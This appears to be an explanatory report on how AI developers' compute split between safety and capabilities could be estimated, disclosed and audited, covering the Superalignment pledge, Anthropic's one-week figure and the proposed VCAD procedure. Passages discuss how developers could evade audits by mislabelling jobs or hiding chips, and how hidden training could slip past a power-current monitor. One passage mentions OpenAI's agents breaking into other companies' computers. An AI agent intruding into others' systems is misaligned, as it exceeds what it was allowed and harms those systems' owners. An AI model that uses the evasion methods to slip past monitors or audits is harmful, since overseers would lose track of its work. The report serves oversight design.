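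Epoch AI has used filings and press reports to divide three companies' spending into broad categories. Two of the companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are smaller Chinese developers that published detailed accounts when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
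| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | Included under staff | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

The figures for Anthropic come from press reports rather than financial accounts. Total costs are the sum of a projected loss of $5.2 billion and revenue of $4.5 billion. A reported gross margin of 40 percent puts the cost of serving customers at 60 percent of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Epoch AI calls these estimates somewhat speculative, but the prospectus allows a rough check. The estimates imply that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025. It spent about $2.3 billion in the first half, which would leave about $4.5 billion for the second. It then spent $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Spending would therefore have roughly doubled every six months, so the press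 reports look about right.

By these estimates, Anthropic put about 60 percent of its compute spending into research in 2025. That gives outsiders a fair idea of how much it spends on research, but none of the categories shows how much of that goes to safety. The chips that safety researchers use are counted under research compute, and their salaries are counted under staff costs.

### How developers spend their research compute

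A developer's research compute includes much more than the training of the models it releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of this compute that went to final training runs, the ones that directly produced released models. The share was 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai over 12-month periods that ended in 2025. The rest went to other R&D, such as small experiments, generating training data, and models the companies never released.

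For most models, the cost of a final run comes from an estimate of how many arithmetic operations it took:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu used a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second for most models, utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for the main training stage, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A hypothetical run of 10²⁴ operations would cost about $2.2 million at 25 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. Across the full ranges, it could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. Denain and Wu drew values from the ranges 50,000 times to see how much this uncertainty affected the totals.

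The figure for OpenAI needed other assumptions. Epoch AI started from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The reported figures were $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving customers, and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, which made the research cost $2 billion in 2024. It didn't know how OpenAI distinguished research from training, so it combined them, for a total of $5 billion. If OpenAI had spread the research cost over three years instead, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would fall from 9.6 to 8 percent.

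Epoch AI based its estimate for GPT-4.5, one of the largest models in the calculation, on chips and time instead of the number of operations. It assumed that OpenAI had used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. It based the range for the number of chips partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona.

An outsider monitoring AI research by watching for large training runs could have detected every final run at OpenAI in 2024 and still missed about nine tenths of the company's research spending.

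But outsiders can learn almost nothing about safety from it. The other nine tenths include most safety experiments and most capabilities experiments, and the bills don't separate the two. The final runs are also mixed, since they usually include training on human preferences. OpenAI's final runs could have taken 9.6 percent of its research compute in 2024 whether it spent 1 percent or 40 percent of that compute on safety.

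These figures are also shares of spending, not of computation. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers look for faults. Experiments therefore probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending. If safety research consists mostly of small experiments, its share of computation is likely to be smaller than its share of spending too.

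### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the largest developers were using at the end of 2025. It converts different chips into H100 equivalents based on how many operations each can perform. Its ranges are 90 percent intervals.

| Developer | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
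| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimate of OpenAI's chips starts from the company's statement that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert power into a number of chips, using the mix of chips Nvidia sold each year and the power each type needs. This method gave 1.74 million H100 equivalents, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gave 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 and 384,000.

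The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The figure for its power capacity, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for investors, and a rival may have reasons to misstate it. That figure would give Anthropic about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year. For Google DeepMind and Meta, it is hard to decide which of the parent company's chips to count as the AI laboratory's.

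It also isn't obvious whether to count a cloud company's chips towards a developer's compute when the cloud company uses them to run the developer's model for its own customers. Epoch AI followed the companies' accounting, so it included those chips for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. The choice could change a compute estimate by 10 to 25 percent, which would also change the estimated share of total compute that goes to safety.

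Epoch AI estimates that research and serving customers each took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and that research took more than half in 2024. Spending figures are consistent with the 2025 split. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected research compute spending for that year at about $9 billion, which is 55 percent of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing.

Outsiders would find it much harder to estimate how the research half is divided. If OpenAI had used 6 percent of its research compute for safety, that would be about 52,000 H100 equivalents, while the range for OpenAI's total is more than 900,000 wide. Better data on power and chip sales could narrow that range, but outsiders still couldn't identify the safety share, because safety experiments use the same chip models as other research and those chips draw much the same power.

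Outside estimates could still help test whether a declaration is complete. If OpenAI had declared 900,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, that would have been far below the bottom of Epoch AI's range, and OpenAI would have had to explain the gap. But a smaller omission would go undetected. If OpenAI really had 1.74 million and declared 1.4 million, its figure would be well within the range, even though it left out 340,000 H100 equivalents, more than six times the hypothetical 52,000 that went to safety.

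## What developers have published about their own split

A developer can measure how its chips are used directly, because its own software assigns the jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a figure for safety's share of their compute. In 2023 OpenAI promised a share for the next four years, while in 2026 Anthropic reported the share it had measured over a single week.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

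On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and run it on vast amounts of compute. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The announcement also invited researchers to apply to the team, so OpenAI could benefit from the promise well before it had to deliver the compute.

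The words "to date" limit the pledge to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, so it owed the team none of any chips it bought later. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" when it reported the pledge, which made it sound like a share of everything OpenAI would obtain over the four years. "Secured" is vaguer, because it could cover only the chips OpenAI was already using or also those it had arranged to rent later. The schedule was unclear even to the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team who said OpenAI never explained whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the compute in the fourth year.

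These readings differ greatly for a fast-growing company. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips in the first year and doubles the number every year. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI's compute more than tripled during 2025, so doubling is a modest assumption. A chip-year is one chip running for a year.

| Reading of the pledge | Chip-years for alignment | Share of all compute over four years |
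|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of the original compute each year | 20,000 | 1.3% |
| 20 percent of the original compute each year | 80,000 | 5.3% |
| 20 percent of all compute over the four years | 300,000 | 20% |

Alignment gets 15 times as much compute under the most generous reading as under the least generous. If the developer chose the smallest total and left most of it until the fourth year, the team might have only 1,000 chips in its first year.

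Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team of about 25 people, ten months after announcing it. Kahn reported a few days later that, according to six people familiar with its work, the team had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to fire Altman, who then returned. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

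OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him and said OpenAI needed to keep increasing its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They also described an approach that relied more on testing models in development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. Kahn reports no figure from either of them for how much compute the team had used.

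The sources' accounts broadly agree with Leike's public statement, so the team probably had much less compute than the pledge led people to expect. It would be harder to prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The announcement did not say how much compute OpenAI had secured, so outsiders could not calculate 20 percent of it. OpenAI also wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could count alignment work done elsewhere in the company. If it had planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, it would not miss its deadline until July 2027. This last defence would sound unconvincing from a company that had disbanded the team and refused its requests, but only OpenAI had the records that could refute it.

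Employees who knew more had reasons to keep quiet. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. People leaving OpenAI had to sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never tried to enforce it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

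### Anthropic's figures for one week

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks of AI and informing the public about them. Five days later, on September 17, 2026, the company published an estimate that safety research had used about 6 percent of its research compute from July 13 to July 20. The two statements are compatible, since "efforts" could include staff time and policy work, but someone who had read only the essay might have guessed a much higher figure.

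The estimate was one of three measurements, alongside how much AI research AI itself performs and how well the company oversees its AI agents. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic included compute because it shows where developers are focusing their efforts and is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

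Anthropic also published a figure of about 12 percent, which news outlets interpreted in two ways. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that safety research used about 12 percent of the compute within AI-driven research and development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that AI-driven work made up about 12 percent of all research compute, in which case the figure would not measure safety research. IT之家 gives the fuller account of the disclosure, so its interpretation is probably right.

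If safety work used 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute and 12 percent of the compute that went to AI-driven work, safety researchers were relying on AI more heavily than their colleagues were. AI-driven work took at most half of all research compute, because 12 percent of any larger share would exceed the 6 percent that safety used in total. If it took a quarter, it used half of the safety compute and about 23 percent of the rest.

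#### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic left mixed-purpose work out of the safety total, and IT之家 reports that the company considers its percentages conservative for that reason. Westover and Sheffield would also rather count too much work as capabilities research than too little.

The total also leaves out the compute for safety classifiers, which are models that check for misuse. Running a classifier protects people but is more like an operating cost than research. A classifier that screens customers' requests also needs more compute as requests increase, so if Anthropic counted it as research, the safety share could rise because the company was selling more. A separate figure for classifiers would still help anyone who wants to know how much Anthropic spends on preventing harm.

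#### Why one week is not enough

A single measurement cannot show whether the safety share is rising or falling, and the week measured may not have been typical. Suppose a company's research uses 100 units of compute, of which safety research steadily uses 6 and one large training run uses 40. When the run ends, the company lends those chips to customers for a week. Research then uses 60 units, so the safety share rises from 6 to 10 percent, although the safety teams have changed nothing.

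Later figures would help if Anthropic calculated them the same way. The July week could serve as a baseline because it came just before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' computers, and about two months before Amodei called for slowing down. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if developers coordinate on pacing, and IT之家 reports that the company hopes to keep publishing them. Larsen and Dean suggest that developers publish a compute disclosure every two weeks, which would make an unusual week much easier to spot.

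#### Compute and effort

The 6 percent is the share of computing Anthropic devoted to safety, which is a poor guide to how hard its staff worked on it. The company points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models.

A small percentage of research compute can still be a lot of money. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, or about $430 million a week. If 60 percent of that went to research, the proportion Epoch AI's estimates imply for 2025, 6 percent of the research spending would be about $15 million a week.

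But safety teams can have a small share of the compute either because they need little or because managers have refused them more. Superalignment's members said their requests were turned down, and Kahn reports that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Readers can't tell from Anthropic's figure which explanation applies. A developer could help by also publishing how many chip-hours its safety teams requested and how many they received, though teams might ask for more than they needed if they knew the company would publish the totals.

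#### Checks on the figures

No outsider appears to have checked the 6 percent figure. Even a well-placed evaluator might produce only a rough estimate of the safety share, especially if evaluators disagreed about how to classify projects. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a similarly 'rough' estimate by METR, which put the increase in Anthropic's rate of progress at a doubling, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

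Anthropic describes the measurements as prototypes, and IT之家 reports that comparing companies still requires an agreed method and a way to verify the results independently. In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), Amodei acknowledges that although Anthropic's reports on its models and their risks run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

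Amodei's remedy is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic plans to bring in people from several independent organisations and give them access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics, including the three in the September disclosure. By November, Amodei also wanted the law to require embedded evaluators. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, embedded evaluators with employee-like access are one of five elements that Amodei thinks any effective AI law should contain.

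Evaluators with that access could check the arithmetic, but they could also look at what a supposed safety project had done, ask the researchers why they ran it, and see whether the training teams were using the results. Anthropic might not let them publish all of this, judging by its redactions to METR's assessment. But it has already published the overall percentage, so it would reveal little more by letting evaluators say whether they agreed with it and how large they thought the error might be.

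Anthropic has also promised to report every year on its progress towards its public purpose. Its president, Daniela Amodei, makes the promise in the foreword to the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), where she writes that she would not expect anyone to take that progress on faith. The annual report would be a natural place to publish a yearly safety share, though this would still be the company's own figure unless the evaluators had confirmed it.

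### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

In August 2026 OpenAI published another 20 percent figure, unrelated to its earlier pledge. The company was running a new system to monitor its riskiest work, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the system adds about 20 percent to the compute needed for the work it covers. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold.

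It would be easy to set this beside Anthropic's 6 percent and conclude that OpenAI puts more than three times as much of its compute into safety. But the 20 percent is a percentage of the monitored work, and Anthropic's 6 percent is a percentage of all its research compute. Suppose monitoring covers a fraction c of a developer's research compute and adds 20 percent to the cost of that part. Its share of the new total is

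monitoring share = 0.2c / (1 + 0.2c)

If the system covers a tenth of the research, monitoring takes about 2 percent of research compute. If it covers half, monitoring takes 9 percent, and if it covers everything, 17 percent. OpenAI's statement that the system covers the riskiest work doesn't give outsiders the share of research covered. OpenAI also said it would not bill customers for the extra cost, so some of the monitored work may serve customers rather than research. If so, at least part of the overhead shouldn't be measured as a share of research compute.

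The two companies also measured different activities. Most of OpenAI's 20 percent presumably goes to running monitors, while Anthropic's 6 percent is compute for research. A developer could run a compute-heavy monitor without doing any new safety research, or study monitoring intensively and then run an effective monitor that uses little compute.

Anthropic monitors its agents too. IT之家 describes one system that checks actions before an agent carries them out and another that reviews them afterwards. In August 2026 Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents and found that the first system had blocked about one in 50,000. The second flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of the most serious. Comparing the two companies would require knowing how much compute Anthropic's systems use, or how much OpenAI spends on safety research, and neither can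 be worked out from the 6 percent or the 20 percent.

### The other developers

Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and the leading Chinese developers appear to have published no comparable estimate of how they divide their research compute between safety and capabilities. If Google, Meta or SpaceX did publish one, readers would need to know which of the company's chips it covered.

The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai separate research compute from compute for customers, but they don't divide research compute between safety and capabilities. Investors can use the accounts to judge how much the companies are spending on future products without knowing whether an experiment was about safety. Financial accounts are therefore unlikely to show the share spent on safety unless a regulator requires it or investors start asking for it.

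Outside surveys have mostly organised what developers disclose about particular models. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a survey by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, includes a question about how Anthropic acquired the data used to build its model. The answer quotes the system card, Anthropic's own document about that generation of models. The report helps readers find the disclosure, but the evidence still comes from the company. A question about the share of research devoted to safety would have the same problem, and it would have to cover the company's whole research programme rather than one model.

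Developers sometimes respond to one another's disclosures. In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. On December 4 Kaplan published Anthropic's record in return, noting that companies rarely share this kind of data. The loss curves help outsiders follow how well each company's models have learned to predict text, but two developers with identical curves could devote very different shares of their research compute to safety, such as 1 percent and 20 percent.

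## How computing records become an audited percentage

Anthropic explained how it calculated its figures so that other developers could make the same measurements, according to Wheatley. But outsiders still can't check the figures, because they can't see the company's records. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a remedy, the verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD). Developers would regularly publish how they used their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures against the records.

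Lifland made the general case for VCADs, and Larsen and Dean described a procedure a week later. They published it quickly because they thought the situation was urgent, and they say they aren't very confident in any one detail.

### Logging every job

The developer would start with a database that accounts for every chip-hour it uses. Larsen and Dean sort jobs into four types. Inference means running a trained model, either for customers (external) or for the company's own staff and experiments (internal). For each job, the database would record the kind of chip, the hours used, when the job ran and other details that depend on the type of job.

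| Type of job | Other details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code, datasets, the AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started |
| External inference | Customer's account, model, amount of text, conversation, and whether the company later trains on it |
| Internal inference | User's account, model, amount of text, conversation, whether the company later trains on it, and any research jobs launched |
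| Monitoring | Owner, model, amount of text, conversation, and the jobs it monitors |

The links between jobs matter because a small job can start a large one. A researcher might use a few minutes of chip time to ask an AI agent for help, and the agent might then launch a training run that takes thousands of chip-hours. Without the link, an auditor who found the training run might not know who wanted it or why.

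The log would be missing some conversations because the company has promised certain customers not to store what they write. The auditor could see how much text the model had processed for these customers, but not what it was about.

Larsen and Dean illustrate the log with a few invented entries. One is a research job that used 96,000 chip-hours on GB200s, a recent type of Nvidia chip (for example, 1,000 chips running for four days). Its file names suggest that it trained a model on web text.

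### Converting chips to one unit

A new chip can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one, so the developer has to convert its chip-hours to a common unit. Larsen and Dean suggest H100 equivalents, which Epoch AI also uses.

If one GB200 counts as 2.5 H100s, the training job used 240,000 H100-equivalent hours. Anthropic probably had somewhat more than a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. A developer with a million has 336 million H100-equivalent hours in a two-week reporting period, so the job used about 0.07 percent of them.

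The ratio used to convert between chips can change the safety share. Suppose safety teams use 10,000 hours on H100s while capabilities teams use 90,000 hours on GB200s. Safety's share is 10 percent of the unconverted hours, but 5.3 percent if a GB200 counts as two H100s, 4.3 percent if it counts as 2.5, and 2.7 percent if it counts as four. No ratio is right for every job, because a new chip may be twice as fast at one kind of calculation and four times as fast at another. Larsen and Dean want developers to publish their ratios, so readers would at least notice if a developer changed them from one disclosure to the next.

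### Classifying jobs and estimating idle chips

AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work. Under Larsen and Dean's rule, work with any positive effect on capabilities counts as capabilities work. The 96,000-hour job would clearly count as capabilities work if it did train a more capable model.

Another invented entry is harder to classify. It is a research job that runs an evaluation script on a set of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. The researcher might be testing whether the model cheats, or whether a new training method has made it better at the tasks. Someone would have to read the code or ask the researcher to find out which.

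The developer must also estimate how much of its compute was idle. Some chips are spares, some are down for repairs, and some are in new racks that haven't started work. A developer that wanted to conceal experiments could report the chips that ran them as idle, so it isn't enough to assume that any time missing from the log was idle.

### Adding up the example disclosure

Larsen and Dean give two example disclosures for the same developer, one while it isn't slowing down and one after it has moved compute away from capabilities research.

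| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with results later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| Total | 100% | 100% |

The 1 percent in the second column is the difference between two of Larsen and Dean's figures, 20 percent for the developer's capabilities total and 19 percent for its capabilities research. They don't state the 1 percent themselves.

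They describe the 2 percent in the first column as part of the 19 percent for customers, but then the column adds up to only 98 percent. Both columns add up to 100 percent if the compute that feeds into training is counted separately, so the description is probably a mistake and customers get 21 percent in all. An auditor would have to resolve such a discrepancy in a real disclosure, because 2 percent of all compute is half of what this developer uses for non-capabilities research.

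The 96,000-hour training job would contribute about 0.07 percentage points to the 64 percent. That is too small to detect in a figure rounded to the nearest whole number, so readers would rely on the auditor to confirm that the company had counted the job.

Along with the shares, Larsen and Dean want the developer to publish its method, an estimate of the error rate, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of some of its non-capabilities projects. Lifland thinks publication is desirable but less essential than the audit. A regulator could enforce a limit using confidential figures, but the public would learn only that the auditor was satisfied.

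### What an auditor could inspect

An auditor could begin by checking the totals. If a company has a million H100 equivalents, its logged jobs and idle time should add up to 336 million H100-equivalent hours over two weeks. If they add up to only 320 million, the company has to explain the difference.

The auditor could then open individual entries to read the code, look at the datasets and question the jobs' owners. Links between jobs would help show whether a supposed safety project had supplied data to the teams that train new models. A company under a limit on capabilities research has no reason to overstate how much it does, so the auditor could concentrate on jobs the company had placed in other categories.

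Physical measurements can check some of the labels without relying on the company's software. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable, to record 23.4 hours of the electric current drawn by a chip that was idle, training a model or running one. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to the current during permitted work (idling and running a model), and it flagged anything that looked different. This method needed no examples of forbidden training.

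The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in one of five ways. In one test, short episodes of training alternated with declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

A monitor like this could expose training on chips that a developer had declared idle or assigned to customers. But it would not distinguish safety training from capabilities training. It might also miss research that doesn't involve training, since chips running a model for the company's engineers may draw much the same current as chips running one for customers.

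False alarms could become a nuisance too. If every chip produced one every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour, although a rate based on a single alarm is unreliable. Kimpson also found that an operator who secretly ran training during the initial recording of permitted work could later run hidden training without triggering an alarm.

### What a sample of 30 projects can reveal

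The published project descriptions would cover a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the chip-hours it used. This makes it hard to hide one big project among many small ones. Suppose a developer has 1,000 such projects, and one mislabelled project uses 10 percent of their combined compute. If every project had the same chance of selection, a sample of 30 would include the mislabelled one only 3 percent of the time.

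When the sample is proportional to compute, the chance of drawing mislabelled work at least once is

1 − (1 − m)³⁰

where m is the mislabelled fraction of the compute in the category. The formula assumes independent draws, so the same project can come up more than once. If 10 percent of the compute is mislabelled, the chance is about 96 percent. If 2 percent is mislabelled, it is about 45 percent, and the auditor would need 149 draws to raise it to 95 percent.

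The auditor must also recognise the mislabelled project, which may come with a plausible explanation of how it helps safety. If the auditor recognises a fraction r of the mislabelled work in the sample, the chance of catching any of it becomes 1 − (1 − rm)³⁰.

| Mislabelled compute | Auditor recognises all of it | Half of it | A fifth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 79% | 45% |
| 2% | 45% | 26% | 11% |

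Drawing a new sample every two weeks would improve the odds of catching mislabelled compute. If a developer mislabelled 2 percent of the compute all year and the auditor had a one-in-five chance of recognising it each time it was drawn, the chance of catching some would rise from 11 percent with one sample to 96 percent with 26. But an auditor who believes a researcher's explanation in January will probably believe it again in February, so the real chance would be lower.

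Finding no mislabelled work in a sample is still informative if the auditor is good at recognising it. If at least 10 percent of the compute were mislabelled, a perfect auditor would have less than a 5 percent chance of finding nothing wrong in 30 draws. In the example disclosure, non-capabilities research takes 4 percent of all compute, so 10 percent of it is only 0.4 percent of the developer's total.

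The auditor should draw the sample, and only after the developer has finalized its labels. Otherwise the developer could pick 30 uncontroversial projects, or correct the doubtful labels once it knew which projects were in the sample.

### An error of about 6 percent

Larsen and Dean think the basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. Their diagram marks seven possible attacks, most of them on the logging system. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under "significant adversarial pressure".

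They don't state in their summary of this result what the 6 percent is a percentage of. The table shows four possibilities for the example developer, which declares that 4 percent of its compute goes to non-capabilities research. The last column assumes the worst case, in which the whole error is capabilities work that the developer labelled as non-capabilities research.

| Meaning of "6 percent" | Error as a share of all compute | Lowest true share for non-capabilities research |
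|---|---|---|
| 6 percent of all compute | 6% | 0% |
| 6 percent of all research compute | 4.1% | 0% |
| 6 percent of capabilities research compute | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| 6 percent of non-capabilities research compute | 0.2% | 3.8% |

The first meaning is the most likely. Larsen and Dean want to limit capabilities work as a share of all compute, so the most useful error estimate is the share that could go to capabilities without the auditor noticing. Under their 15 percent ceiling, a developer might then be using 21 percent of its compute for capabilities. That would weaken the ceiling, but 21 percent is still much less than the 66 percent in the first example.

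With an error that large, the auditor might be unable to distinguish a small safety share from zero. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic uses 6 percent of its research compute for safety. If research takes about 60 percent of the company's total compute, as Epoch AI estimates for 2025, safety gets about 3.6 percent of the total, which is less than the possible error. A regulator could more easily confirm that a developer meets a large minimum. If a developer declared that a quarter of its compute went to safety, the true share would be at least 19 percent even after allowing for the error.

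The worst case may be too pessimistic, because the effect of an error depends on its cause. Suppose the example developer labels its jobs correctly but conceals extra chips, equal to 6 percent of its declared compute, and uses them all for capabilities research. The share for non-capabilities research falls only from 4 to 3.8 percent. Mislabelling could reduce this share to zero, but the auditor checks for that directly in the sample of 30 projects. The auditor could therefore be confident that the share was above zero but unsure of the total for capabilities. Publishing separate error estimates for hidden chips and mislabelled jobs would help readers.

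### Access, independence and levels of assurance

An auditor would need to be very good at detecting deception to keep the error to 6 percent when a company is trying to cheat. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of audit assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they can rule out deception large enough to matter.

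Brundage and colleagues consider the first level the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors need more access to confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at the whole organisation. In January 2026 they judged that the third and fourth levels were not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

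Their paper covers safety and security in general, while a VCAD audit would answer a narrower and possibly easier question about compute. But if the top levels can't yet be achieved, the 6 percent is better understood as a target for future audits than as the precision an auditor could promise today. A first-level audit could still catch a developer's careless mistakes and clumsy lies.

Brundage and colleagues think auditors should be able to see compute allocation, as well as the inner workings of models, training processes and governance records, and to interview staff. How much access they get would depend on the audit's scope and the level of assurance. They also think auditors should choose their own measures and criteria instead of just confirming the company's. An auditor of a VCAD could then reject a developer's conversion ratios or its treatment of mixed-purpose work.

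Audit findings can also go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. A finding about a developer's safety share might lapse, for instance, when the developer opens a large data centre or starts using AI agents for a new part of its research.

Several safeguards have been proposed to keep auditors independent. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with developers, and people would have to wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor. Standard contract terms would keep companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. An official body would oversee the auditors, as one does for auditors of company accounts in the United States.

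It is hard to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that OpenAI paid for the AI credits METR used to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. An investigator that will need more credits for its next case may hesitate to offend the company that provides them, though this doesn't show that METR was lenient. California has since passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028.

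Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know where auditors lack access, but their organisations could gain work and influence if audits became standard.

### Measuring staff time and spending

A compute audit reveals little about work that needs few chips, so a developer could also report how its researchers spend their time and how it spends its money. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, include both in their proposed measures of how far AI has taken over AI research. They think a company could fairly easily track its number of researchers, its distribution of compute, and the capital share of its research spending. Tracking researchers' time would take somewhat more effort, and they suggest that outside organisations develop software for it.

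Staff time is harder to audit than compute because the logging system records chip-hours automatically, while timesheets depend on researchers' own accounts. Suppose a researcher spends the morning supervising ten AI agents, six on safety experiments and four on capabilities. The researcher could divide the morning by the number of agents, the attention each one needed, or the importance of the work. An auditor could compare the timesheets with messages and code changes, but that would intrude on employees' privacy. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share some sensitive measures only with auditors or selected government officials.

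The capital share is the part of research spending that goes to compute and other equipment rather than to people. A rising share may be a sign that machines are doing more of the research. MiniMax and Z.ai are the two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong. Based on their accounts, and counting all their staff as researchers, compute makes up about 75 percent of MiniMax's combined spending on compute and staff, and 72 percent of Z.ai's.

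A developer could also calculate the capital share separately for its safety teams. If a company spends $1 billion on researchers and $4 billion on research compute, with $200 million of each going to safety, its capital share is 80 percent overall, 50 percent for safety, and about 83 percent for all other research. The auditor should ask the company to explain a gap that wide.

Financial auditors already check a company's bills, so total spending is probably the easiest of these measures to verify. But to work out how much of it went to safety, the company would have to use the same job log it uses for the compute shares, so any mislabelling would affect both figures. Agreement between the two shares would therefore be weak evidence that either was right.

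Chan and colleagues also recommend tracking whether AI automates safety research as quickly as capabilities research, for example through staff surveys and tests of what AI systems can do. If AI triples the output of capabilities researchers but only doubles that of safety researchers, safety research falls behind even if its share of researchers' time stays the same.

### Cost, secrecy and gaming

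Audits would probably cost little compared with what developers spend on compute. Stan reports that METR's investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Spending that much on audits every two weeks would come to about $10 million a year. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the audits would cost about 0.03 percent as much as the compute, and even audits thirty times as expensive would cost less than 1 percent as much.

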